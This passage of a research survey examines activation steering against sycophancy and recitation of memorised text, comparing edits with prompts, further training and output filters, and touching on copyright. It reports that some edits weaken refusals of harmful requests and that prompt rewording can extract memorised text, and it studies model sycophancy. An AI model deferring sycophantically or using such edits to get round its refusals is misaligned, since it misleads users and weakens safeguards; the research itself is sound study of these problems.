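They measured the problem on Pythia-2.8B by counting near-copies, which are replies very close in meaning to the memorised text that don't match it exactly. A weak edit lowered exact recitation from 53.5% to 24.8% but raised near-copies from 30.7% to 35.6%. The strongest edit lowered exact recitation to 4.6% and near-copies to 19.8%. Similarity of meaning is a rough measure, because two accurate accounts of the same facts will also be similar. Still, the results suggest that weak edits turn some exact copies into loose ones.

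Rewording the prompt had defeated several unlearning methods. Zhang and colleagues requested the personal records in five ways, including a paraphrased request and requests for individual details. For records with three copies, the strong edit with the one-token gate still kept full recovery at or below 1% for every wording. But this edit also reduced maths accuracy to 22%, so the model may have been too damaged to answer many questions properly, whatever their wording.

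None of these tests used books. The passages that Pythia and GPT-Neo recite from the Pile include a lot of web boilerplate, such as sign-up notices, trademark statements and page menus. The other tests used maths problems, abstracts, financial news and invented records. Suri and colleagues did use books, but they tested only the opening lines, which many websites quote. Also, 25 of their 40 titles first appeared before 1930, so the original texts are out of copyright in the United States.

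Famous books may be a harder case for Gated Subspace Steering because the method needs a reference model that has had less exposure to the text, and a reference model may well have memorised the opening of Harry Potter too. If both models give a token a probability of 0.9, the signal is zero, and the calibration treats the token as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they gradually exposed the reference model to the test passages, and the AUROC for detecting memorised passages fell from 0.92 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

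An early copy of the same model could serve as the reference, but few developers publish one. A good test would use an open model that has memorised a whole copyrighted novel, as Llama 3.1 70B has memorised the first Harry Potter book. It would measure how many exact or near-exact passages someone could still extract with the edit switched on, and whether the model could still discuss the plot.

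## What else changes when activations are edited?

Edits against sycophancy can make a model agree less often with true statements, and edits against recitation can raise its perplexity on ordinary text. Both effects are close to the behaviour that the edit targets, but edits also change behaviour that seems unrelated. A model steered to make up fewer facts may give different answers about politics, and a model steered too hard may repeat one word over and over.

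### Why one edit moves several behaviours

Suppose a later layer reads some other property of an activation $h$ by taking its dot product with a unit vector $r$. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation, so the reading changes by

$$r\cdot(h+\alpha v) - r\cdot h = \alpha\,(r\cdot v)$$

In the earlier two-number example, $v = (2,-1)$ and $\alpha = -0.5$. If another property is read along $r = (0.8, 0.6)$, then $r \cdot v = 1$ and the edit unintentionally lowers that property's reading by 0.5. The reading stays the same only if $r$ is at right angles to $v$.

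A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model fits them in by letting their directions overlap slightly. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) suggest that this overlap is why edits have side effects, but they don't test it.

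Overlap between steering directions at the edited layer can't fully explain side effects. The dot product of two directions is the same in either order, so if only overlap mattered, the effect of steering behaviour A on B would have the same sign as the effect of steering B on A. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, depending on the model. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

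This can happen because later layers transform the edit before it affects the output. If a matrix $W$ approximates what those layers do, the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is roughly $r_j \cdot W v_i$. Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and that behaviours A and B have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, for both steering and reading. These directions don't overlap at all. Yet steering towards A changes the reading of B by −0.5, and steering towards B changes the reading of A by +0.5.

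Ong and colleagues estimated $W$ from unedited text and used it to forecast side effects. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Researchers often check instead whether two steering directions have a low cosine similarity. Even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. In 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affected another, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine and the side effect. The correlation was 0.04 when he compared only their sizes, ignoring signs. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that an edit won't affect another behaviour.

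### How far the side effects reach

Ong and colleagues ran the widest survey, which covered 67 behaviours in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They found working steering directions for 47 to 52 of the behaviours in each model. For each direction, they generated replies at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent, and had another language model score every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

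Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 over the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate and explanatory or more terse. Many side effects may therefore be changes in style, though reply length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. Scores from a second model, from a different family, mostly matched the original scores, but human raters confirmed the ordering on only four of 15 behaviours, so some of these effects may reflect biases in the judge models.

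Siu and colleagues studied fewer edits but used established tests. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on refusal, hallucination and bias, using five methods, and checked for changes on 18 datasets. Their measure of entanglement is the typical size of the change on the $n$ datasets outside the targeted area:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{edited}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

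Here $y_d$ is the unedited model's score on dataset $d$. Because the differences are squared, an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size, so $E$ measures how much the scores change, not how much they worsen.

Social behaviours, which include sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, were among the most affected, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. An edit aimed at something else can therefore make a model more sycophantic. Edits against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right. Gemma 2 2B moved left and Llama 3.1 8B moved right, so using a test on one model to predict the other's shift would have given the wrong direction.

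The most widespread changes came from edits that suppress refusals, which a developer trying to improve a chatbot would have no reason to use. Successful edits against hallucination generally had small side effects, with exceptions such as the political shifts. The benchmark didn't include an edit against sycophancy. Still, edits meant to be harmless can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, so developers should test refusals again after any edit.

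Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, but this is limited evidence that reasoning was unharmed, because the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice and Siu and colleagues had discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions much on ordinary instructions. Raj also chose edits that did little damage on three multiple-choice benchmarks, then tried them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where the model has to write out a solution. Accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. With only 64 problems, just 14 of the 56 individual drops were clear. The average is still worrying, because a small disturbance at each token has many more chances to cause an error in a long calculation than in a single-letter answer.

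### Why the same edit helps one user and hurts another

An edit can reduce sycophancy on average but increase it for some users. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by 3 on 60% of questions and raises them by 2 on the other 40%. The log-odds fall by 1 on average, but users who ask questions in the second group are more likely to get a sycophantic answer than before.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B, both now obsolete. They used 40 sets of questions, including one on sycophancy, and measured how the log-odds of the target answer to each question changed with steering strength. On several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the questions.

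Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues made A and B the target answer equally often, but the models were still easier to steer towards A on some question sets and towards B on others.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives a more general explanation of why steering can be unreliable. It tested CAA on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences within contrast pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction.

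These two sets of pairs have the same average difference, so CAA would produce the same vector from both:

| Differences within the pairs | Average | Cosine of each with the average |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) and (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| (5, −4) and (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.98 and −0.80 |

In the lower row, the vector suits one question but points in nearly the wrong direction for the other. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational, but it gives developers an easy check to run before using a vector. Rewriting the prompts helped less, as seven kinds of prompt produced noticeably different vectors that worked about equally well.

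Steering can also fail for a particular prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a 2026 paper, groups failed attempts by what the activations looked like. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the concept family, the activation had a negative component along the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model wasn't representing the concept for that prompt. In another 10–27% of failures, the model was highly sensitive to small disturbances, and steering had almost no effect on the intended answer.

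More recent tests of sycophancy are more encouraging on average. Raj built directions from questions about language technology and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 tests. Edits that had clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other. The edits also reduced sycophancy in free text, from 2.29 out of 4 to 1.35 as rated by a judge model. But steering hallucination in *either* direction raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08, so the edit meant to reduce made-up claims slightly increased them.

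Edits may also worsen replies to prompts in languages they weren't built for. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits built for English on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The edits often still had the intended effect, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent.

### How damage grows with strength

An edit must be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it damages the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers still tune the strength case by case.

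The usual explanation for the damage is that later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, and a large edit creates activations unlike those. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this by assuming that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. These assumptions are plausible, but the paper does not prove them.

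Simple geometry also contributes. In most current models, each layer rescales an activation to a standard size before using it. Suppose an edit adds a vector at right angles to the activation and $s$ times as long. After rescaling, the original activation's contribution shrinks to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

of its former size. That is 89% at $s = 0.5$, 71% at $s = 1$ and 32% at $s = 3$. Because the edit adds the same vector at every token, the activations for different words also become more alike, which may help explain why heavily steered models get stuck on one word.

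Output can degrade quite suddenly as the edit gets stronger. In Buchan's tests, agreement on sycophantic topics fell from about 93% without an edit to 33% at strength 1 and 9% at strength 2, while more than 88% of answers remained valid. At strength 4, fewer than 68% were valid. Going from strength 2 to 4 reduced valid answers by at least 20 points, although it could have removed at most another nine points of sycophantic agreement.

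Subtler damage starts at lower edit strengths. In Raj's experiments, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and the increase had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the strength of the edit relative to the size of the activations. Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of controlling a model, most of them activation edits, and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. There can still be a useful range of strengths. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes steering a model towards seven types of question. For five of them, the effect grew with strength before fluency and formatting got worse.

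With weak edits, a user might notice only that replies are longer, more cautious or more abrupt. Stronger edits may make replies clumsy or cause them to wander off the question. Still stronger edits can disrupt the text more severely. For an art installation, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had a small Llama model continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* indefinitely, and steered the prose between calm and storm. The model sometimes wrote "sailors" again and again, moved the story to a landscape with twin moons, or broke off to recommend a crisis hotline.

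A judge model classed 65% of passages as degenerate under ordinary steering, compared with 50% without steering. A high baseline is expected when a model with 3 billion parameters is repeatedly given its own output as input. In this setting, degenerate passages can also lead to more degenerate passages. Without any intervention, 82% of continuations were clean when the preceding ten passages were clean, compared with only 28% when all ten were degenerate. In a long conversation, one badly steered reply could make the next one worse.

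Raj compared 288 sets of three replies, two with the edit (one in each direction) and one without it. In 12 sets, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

### What gates and better directions can reduce

Siu and colleagues tested the kind of gate that Lee, Padhi and colleagues had used for refusals. It generally caused less entanglement than applying the strongest edits everywhere, and was similarly or more effective. It did poorly on bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, and the gate activated when it shouldn't have. Even with the gate, an edit against hallucination made Llama 3.1 8B far more biased on one test.

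In tests by Hassani and colleagues, making the size of the edit depend on the activation protected maths ability but not general knowledge. Subtracting a fixed vector damaged general performance, even when they edited single attention heads and experts instead of whole blocks.

Better edits can also reduce the damage, even without a gate. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes an edit to the queries in attention heads. A head compares each token's query $q$ with the key $k$ of an earlier token, and $q \cdot k$ helps determine how much attention the earlier token gets. If an edit $e$ is at right angles to $k$, then $(q+e)\cdot k = q\cdot k$, so the attention score doesn't change. The method based on this principle kept over 95% of the effect of an ordinary edit to the queries and lost less than 10% on general tests. It also did better than two conditional methods, so a gate isn't always the best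 remedy.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests how much of the steering effect remains when the text must meet a minimum quality score. For steering emotions, raising that minimum from 75 to 90 out of 100 cut CAA's percentage increase in the target by 94 points, compared with 64 for the paper's own subspace method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that text from Qwen3.6-27B became less coherent as a uniform edit was made stronger, and that two alternative methods moved the activations much less.

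Yang and colleagues found that edits trained directly tended to offer a better balance between the intended change and side effects than directions computed from averages. One trained edit with a built-in gate raised the expression of a target concept by 1.30 points on a two-point scale, but still lowered the normalised scores on other tests by an average of 0.12.

A probe can also reject bad output after the model has generated it. Wei and colleagues had the model write several candidate passages and discarded those that a probe classed as degenerate. With the longest context, this reduced degenerate passages by a factor of two to three, but the text followed the intended pattern of calm and storm less closely. Constantly steering away from degeneration made no detectable difference.

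There is much less evidence on variation between users. Most of these comparisons report averages, so they don't show whether a gate or a better direction reduces the number of people for whom an edit backfires.

### Running costs and access

Steering needs very little computation. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token, while adding a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 additions. Even ablation at all 32 layers would add less than a ten-thousandth to the total. As Tan and colleagues point out, steering also adds no tokens to the prompt, so it uses none of the context window. The actual delay depends on how efficiently the software interrupts the model to make the change.

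More elaborate methods can require far more computation. Wei and colleagues' adaptive steering generates a passage with each of eight settings and keeps one, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary generation.

Checking for side effects also takes a lot of work. Ong and colleagues' survey took about 128,000 replies per model, each scored on 67 behaviours, for a total of more than 8 million scores. Their forecasts needed only 1,288 to 2,039 unedited replies per model, so a developer could use the forecasts to decide which side effects to test first. Developers have to repeat much of this work for each new model, because the best layer to edit and the side effects both vary between models.

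Anyone with suitable hardware can edit an open model, but usually only the provider can edit a closed commercial one. The surveys of the damage from editing by Ong, Siu and Yang and their colleagues cover open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat them on the much larger closed models that most people use.

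## When is an edit better than a prompt, further training or an output filter?

To reduce sycophancy, it is usually worth trying a prompt before an edit. A prompt takes little effort, and in the broadest comparison so far no edit had a stronger effect than a good prompt without also doing more damage. An edit is more useful when the model doesn't follow the prompt, or when someone needs to adjust the strength of the effect. Developers who can retrain the model can also use training methods, some of which have reduced sycophancy with little loss of general ability. To prevent recitation of memorised text, a filter on the finished output leaves ordinary replies unchanged, whereas the edits tested on larger models have altered them.

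### Asking the model not to defer

Genadi and colleagues compared their edit to attention heads with a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation. It told the model to stay truthful and not to go along with a user who was wrong:

| Model and method | First answers right | Right after the challenge | Capitulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no change | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% |
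| Gemma-3-4B, prompt | 62.8% | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, head edit | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no change | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt | 58.5% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, head edit | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% |

On Gemma, the prompt made first answers about ten points more accurate, but the model still gave up the same share of its right answers when the user objected. On Llama, the prompt reduced capitulation about half as much as the edit did.

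Which method leaves users with more right answers depends on how often they object. Let $c$ be the share of answers that users challenge, and suppose they challenge right and wrong answers equally often, as in the test. Gemma's final accuracy, in percent, is then

$$\text{prompt: } 62.8 - 14.7c \qquad\qquad \text{edit: } 54.8 - 1.2c$$

The edit outperforms the prompt only if users challenge more than 59% of answers, or more than 87% on Llama. Real users probably object much less often, so the prompt gives more right answers overall, even though the edit is better at preventing capitulation. Using both might be better still, but the study doesn't test that.

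The prompt also had no effect on Gemma's capitulation rate on MMLU or the ARC science questions. On Llama, it lowered the MMLU rate from 63.9% to 58.3%, about the same as the 58.8% achieved with the edit.

Hassani and colleagues found that a prompt can increase sycophancy. When they told three mixture-of-experts models to answer objectively, the effect of the user's opinion on the log-odds grew by 29% in OLMoE, 8% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 24% in Granite. Their conditional edit removed 60–87% of that effect. They conclude that prompting can't replace an edit, but they report only one instruction, whereas they tried each kind of subtraction in 45 settings (nine sets of components at five strengths). Trying as many prompts might have turned up one that worked. In the tests of PCA-guided scaling, putting examples in the prompt reduced sycophantic answers about as much as CAA did.

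### Edits against prompts on hundreds of targets

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison on two Gemma 2 chat models. They took 500 concepts and tried to make the models express each one while answering ordinary instructions, so that a reply about cooking might bring in the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

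$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. An edit that forces the concept into a reply therefore scores zero if the reply no longer makes sense.

For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. For the edits, Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. These are the average scores:

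| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The probe detected concepts about as well as any method, with an AUROC of 0.94, but steered worse than almost all of them. Prompting also improved with model size. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

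Wu and colleagues rank prompting first, fine-tuning second and steering third. That ranking depends on counting LoReFT as fine-tuning. LoReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small trained function to change the activations, so it is an activation edit. With LoReFT classified as an edit, the best edit beat both forms of weight training, and only prompting did better. The simple mean difference, which most sycophancy experiments use, did badly under either classification.

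Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders because it used poorly chosen and poorly labelled features. When a supervised method selected and labelled the features, the autoencoders came close to the LoRA score. The correction is fair, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting. The supervised method also needs labelled examples, and autoencoders were attractive partly because they didn't need any.

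In October 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same two models with newer edits and measured many more side effects, including changes in mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Some edits expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but all of those had larger total side effects. However, users can adjust an edit's strength continuously, which they can't reliably do with a prompt.

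Both benchmarks measure how well a method adds something to a reply. Mentioning a bridge is one of the easiest instructions for a model to follow. Keeping its answer when a user pushes back may be much harder, as the results for Gemma-3-4B and the mixture-of-experts models suggest. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence that edits have significant drawbacks, but weaker evidence that a prompt will fix sycophancy.

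### Steering while the model trains

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). An automated procedure finds each vector from the trait's name and description. A language model writes system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of replies.

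A developer can subtract the sycophancy vector at run time. Another option is preventative steering, which adds the vector while the model trains on data that might make it sycophantic, then stops adding it after training. Suppose that fitting the data requires a component of 5 along the vector, and the model starts with 1. Ordinary training has to change the weights to supply the other 4. If the software adds 3 during training, the weights need to supply only 1 more, so the component is 2 instead of 5 once the software stops adding the vector.

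In a follow-up post, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changes. They fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with increasing amounts of the vector. At the highest strength, the scores were:

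| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Only Llama's sycophancy fell by more than half. Both Qwen models remained far more sycophantic than before the training. Tang and colleagues brought every score below 6%, usually with coherent text, by subtracting the vector at run time. But they did this to the original models, which had little of either trait to begin with, so we can't tell from these results which method is stronger.

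Tang and colleagues confirm that preventative steering does little harm to general ability, as MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points when the steering strength changed. They didn't measure MMLU under run-time steering, so they didn't test whether preventative steering does less harm.

Refusals changed much more. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, steering against hallucination cut the share of requests that succeeded from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened the refusals, and the steering may only have counteracted that. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench success rate ended where it started, while compliance with unsafe prompts in another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each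 figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

Preventative steering makes sense for a developer who has to train on useful data that includes some sycophantic examples. If the sycophantic examples are easy to identify, deleting them is simpler.

### Training the model to disregard an opinion

A model often answers correctly until the user mentions a view, and consistency training aims to prevent this change. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair each question with a version in which the user favours a wrong answer, then train the model to treat the two alike.

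One form works on outputs. The model answers the plain question, and training teaches it to give that same answer when the opinion is present. The other form works on activations, and turns a temporary edit into a permanent change in the weights. For token $t$ and layer $l$, training reduces the average of

$$\left\|\,h_{t,l}(\text{question with opinion}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain question})\,\right\|^2$$

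where $h^0$ is the activation in the model before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because matching at every position made training unstable.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues ran the model on a question with the user's opinion added and replaced its activations with those from the plain question. Replacing activations at every layer raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing them only at layer 20 gave 65%. Training the same model on activations later reached 64%, a much smaller improvement than replacing them at every layer.

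These are the results for the newer models. The first number is how often the model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the number in brackets is its accuracy on MMLU, both in percent:

| Model | No extra training | Activation consistency | Output consistency | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 73.3 (66.5) | 74.0 (66.0) | 66.1 (65.3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 80.1 (83.3) | 79.5 (82.3) | 72.5 (82.9) |
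| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 86.7 (87.8) | 89.2 (89.1) | 73.0 (89.6) |

On the Gemma models, both forms of consistency training gained about 12 points without reducing general knowledge. Gemini, the only commercial model, was less sycophantic to begin with. Training on its activations gained 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points. Training on its outputs did better. The paper claims that both forms reduce Gemini's susceptibility, but these results give little support for that claim when activation training is used against sycophancy.

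Further training can also make a model much worse. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5, Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. Consistency training avoids this problem by training the model on its own answers.

The two forms of training appear to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the activations for the prompts with and without the user's opinion further apart, yet it made the model about as resistant to opinions as training that brought them together. A model can evidently stop deferring to the user without returning to the activations it would have had if the user had given no opinion.

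Consistency training preserves agreement with users who are right better than plain steering does. It reinforces the answer the model gives when the prompt omits the user's opinion. If that answer is that the Earth is round, the model learns to give the same answer to a user who says so. But where the model is wrong and the user is right, the training teaches it to ignore a helpful hint. Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions and acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. A developer would have to make sure that the opinions the model learns to disregard contain no real evidence.

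Fierro and Roger's *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) carries the idea of a steering vector over to the weights. It involves fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite, then using the difference between their weights as a direction:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{honest}} - \theta_{\text{sycophantic}})$$

$\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. Changes common to both copies cancel out, as the subject of a question does in a contrast pair. The strength $\alpha$ remains adjustable, and subtracting the same direction restores the original model. The method needs two small training runs but no special software at run time.

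### Training away memorised passages

A developer can try to prevent memorisation during training or undo it later. The goldfish loss, introduced in 2024, is meant to prevent it. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token in a passage, while the goldfish loss leaves some tokens out. The model never learns those tokens from the passage, so its output will probably diverge from the original when it reaches one. This doesn't help with a model that has already memorised the text.

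Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, adapt the idea to finished models. Unlearning usually tries to remove a subject altogether, whereas they want a model that can still discuss Harry Potter but can't recite the books. Their method takes a memorised passage, marks one token as a target, skips the next five, marks another, and continues to the end. At each target it removes the memorised token from the model's ten most likely predictions and rescales the rest. Suppose that the model gives "pointing" a probability of 0.90, "looking" 0.06 and "waving" 0.04. Without "pointing", the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. If $z$ stands for the model's ten highest scores and $z_{-x}$ for the same scores without the target token $x$, training reduces

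$$\text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z)\;\big\|\;\text{softmax}(z_{-x})\big)$$

A second term keeps the predictions at all other tokens close to those of the original model. Without this term, the model's general performance dropped sharply.

Russinovich and Salem made four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters memorise ten invented articles of about 380 words each. The models could reproduce more than 360 words of an article before the treatment and only four or five afterwards. After the treatment, they could also reproduce only two to five words of excerpts from ten well-known books that they had memorised in ordinary training.

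Russinovich and Salem call their measure the longest common subsequence, which would normally allow gaps. But two unrelated passages of that length would share more than five words in order, so the measure probably counts unbroken runs. If so, we would expect changing every sixth token to leave runs of about five words, whether the model then writes something new or returns to the memorised text after each substitution. The number of shared word pairs is more informative, because it would stay high if the model kept returning to the text. On the book excerpts it fell to a negligible level, which suggests that the replies did diverge from the memorised text.

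Russinovich and Salem report a loss of under 1% on four standard tests. This is accurate except for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about two points on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, after each of the two treatments. Targeting every token did more harm, lowering one model's score on TruthfulQA by 7% and making it repeat words.

They also searched for prompts that would force a model to produce the opening sentences of Harry Potter. After the treatment, the prompts had to be longer than the text they produced, and the sentences were about as hard to extract as ones the model had never seen. This is encouraging because longer prompts had easily defeated earlier unlearning methods, but they tested only five sentences.

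On these results, Obliviate looks much less damaging than Gated Subspace Steering, which removed much of Qwen2.5-7B's ability to solve maths problems. The tests were very different, though. Obliviate had to suppress ten passages at a time, and its small losses might add up if a developer had to treat thousands of books. Each new complaint would also require a copy of the text and another round of training.

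### Filtering the output

A matching filter compares the model's output with an index of protected text. If it stops any run of 50 matching tokens, a reader sees at most 49 in a row. The filter doesn't change the model, so a reply with no protected text arrives exactly as the model wrote it. But one different token restarts the count, so a model that altered one token in every forty could reproduce a whole chapter. The filter also misses any protected text that isn't in its index.

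A filter can check the model's activations instead of its text. *Preventing Memorized Completions through White-Box Filtering*, a short 2024 paper, describes probes that detect recitation this way. The probes needed fewer training examples than text classifiers and worked better on new material. When a probe detects recitation, the software discards the reply and has the model write another.

An output filter can use the same kind of signal as a gated edit, but a false alarm does less harm. If a gate fires on an ordinary sentence, the edit may spoil it, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Pythia. If a filter wrongly rejects an ordinary reply, the model generates another. The filter can also use readings from the whole passage, while a gate can use only those available before the next token.

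Rejecting replies costs time. If a share $r$ of the model's attempts fail the check, and the attempts are independent, it needs on average

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

attempts. A prompt that leads to recitation 90% of the time takes ten. Under greedy decoding every attempt is identical, so the software also has to add some randomness. The check must be stricter than the gate that Zhang and colleagues used, which fired somewhere in 78.4% of ordinary passages. A filter that rejected a passage on that basis would need 4.6 attempts at a perfectly innocent one. Users would also have to wait for the check before they saw any text, unless the filter worked in short pieces.

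CoTaEval, a benchmark from 2024, compared system prompts, unlearning and filters that act during generation as ways to keep copyrighted text out of replies. None did best on every measure.

### Access, running costs and reversal

The practical differences between these methods often matter as much as their effects:

| Method | Access it requires | Extra work for each reply | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
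| Prompt | The model's input | Reading the extra tokens | Delete it |
| Activation edit | Activations at run time | A few vector operations | Switch it off |
| Consistency training, Obliviate | Weights, and hardware for training | None | Restore the old weights |
| Matching filter | The model's output and an index | Looking up the text | Switch it off |
| Recitation probe | Activations at run time | Writing rejected replies again | Switch it off |

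An edit is as easy to reverse as a prompt, and a provider can apply it for one customer and not another while both use the same weights. Retraining normally requires a separate version of the model for each behaviour, or at least a separate small set of added weights. Edits are therefore useful for experiments and as a stopgap while a developer trains a better model.

The drawback of an edit is that the software has to access the model's activations during every reply. Irpan and colleagues expect output consistency training to be easier to use in production than activation consistency training, because it needs no extra machinery for reading activations. Activation consistency training needs that machinery only during training, but an edit would need it for as long as the model was in service.

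Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft report that companies keep models from reproducing copyrighted text mainly with filters, such as those in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and by training models not to produce it. *Preventing Memorized Completions through White-Box Filtering* describes the production systems of its time as combining small text classifiers with string matching. Both kinds of filter can run outside the model, so a company can replace the model without finding new directions, layers and strengths for an edit.

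## Does suppressing recitation settle the copyright problem?

Suppressing recitation settles only part of the problem. An edit can stop a model sending protected text to users, but it can't undo the copying during training, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Courts disagree about whether those weights can be a copy. A Munich court has twice held that they can, while the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy. The first Munich ruling and the London ruling are under appeal.

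### Three questions in one dispute

More than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. They treat training, the model and its output as separate issues, and an activation edit affects each differently:

| Question | Where the copy would be | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|
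| Did copying works for training infringe? | The training data | It can't undo the copying, though US judges may take safeguards into account |
| Is the trained model a copy of a work it can recite? | The weights | Nothing in the weights, though the copy may be harder to prove |
| Does a recited reply infringe? | The text sent to the user | How often such replies occur |

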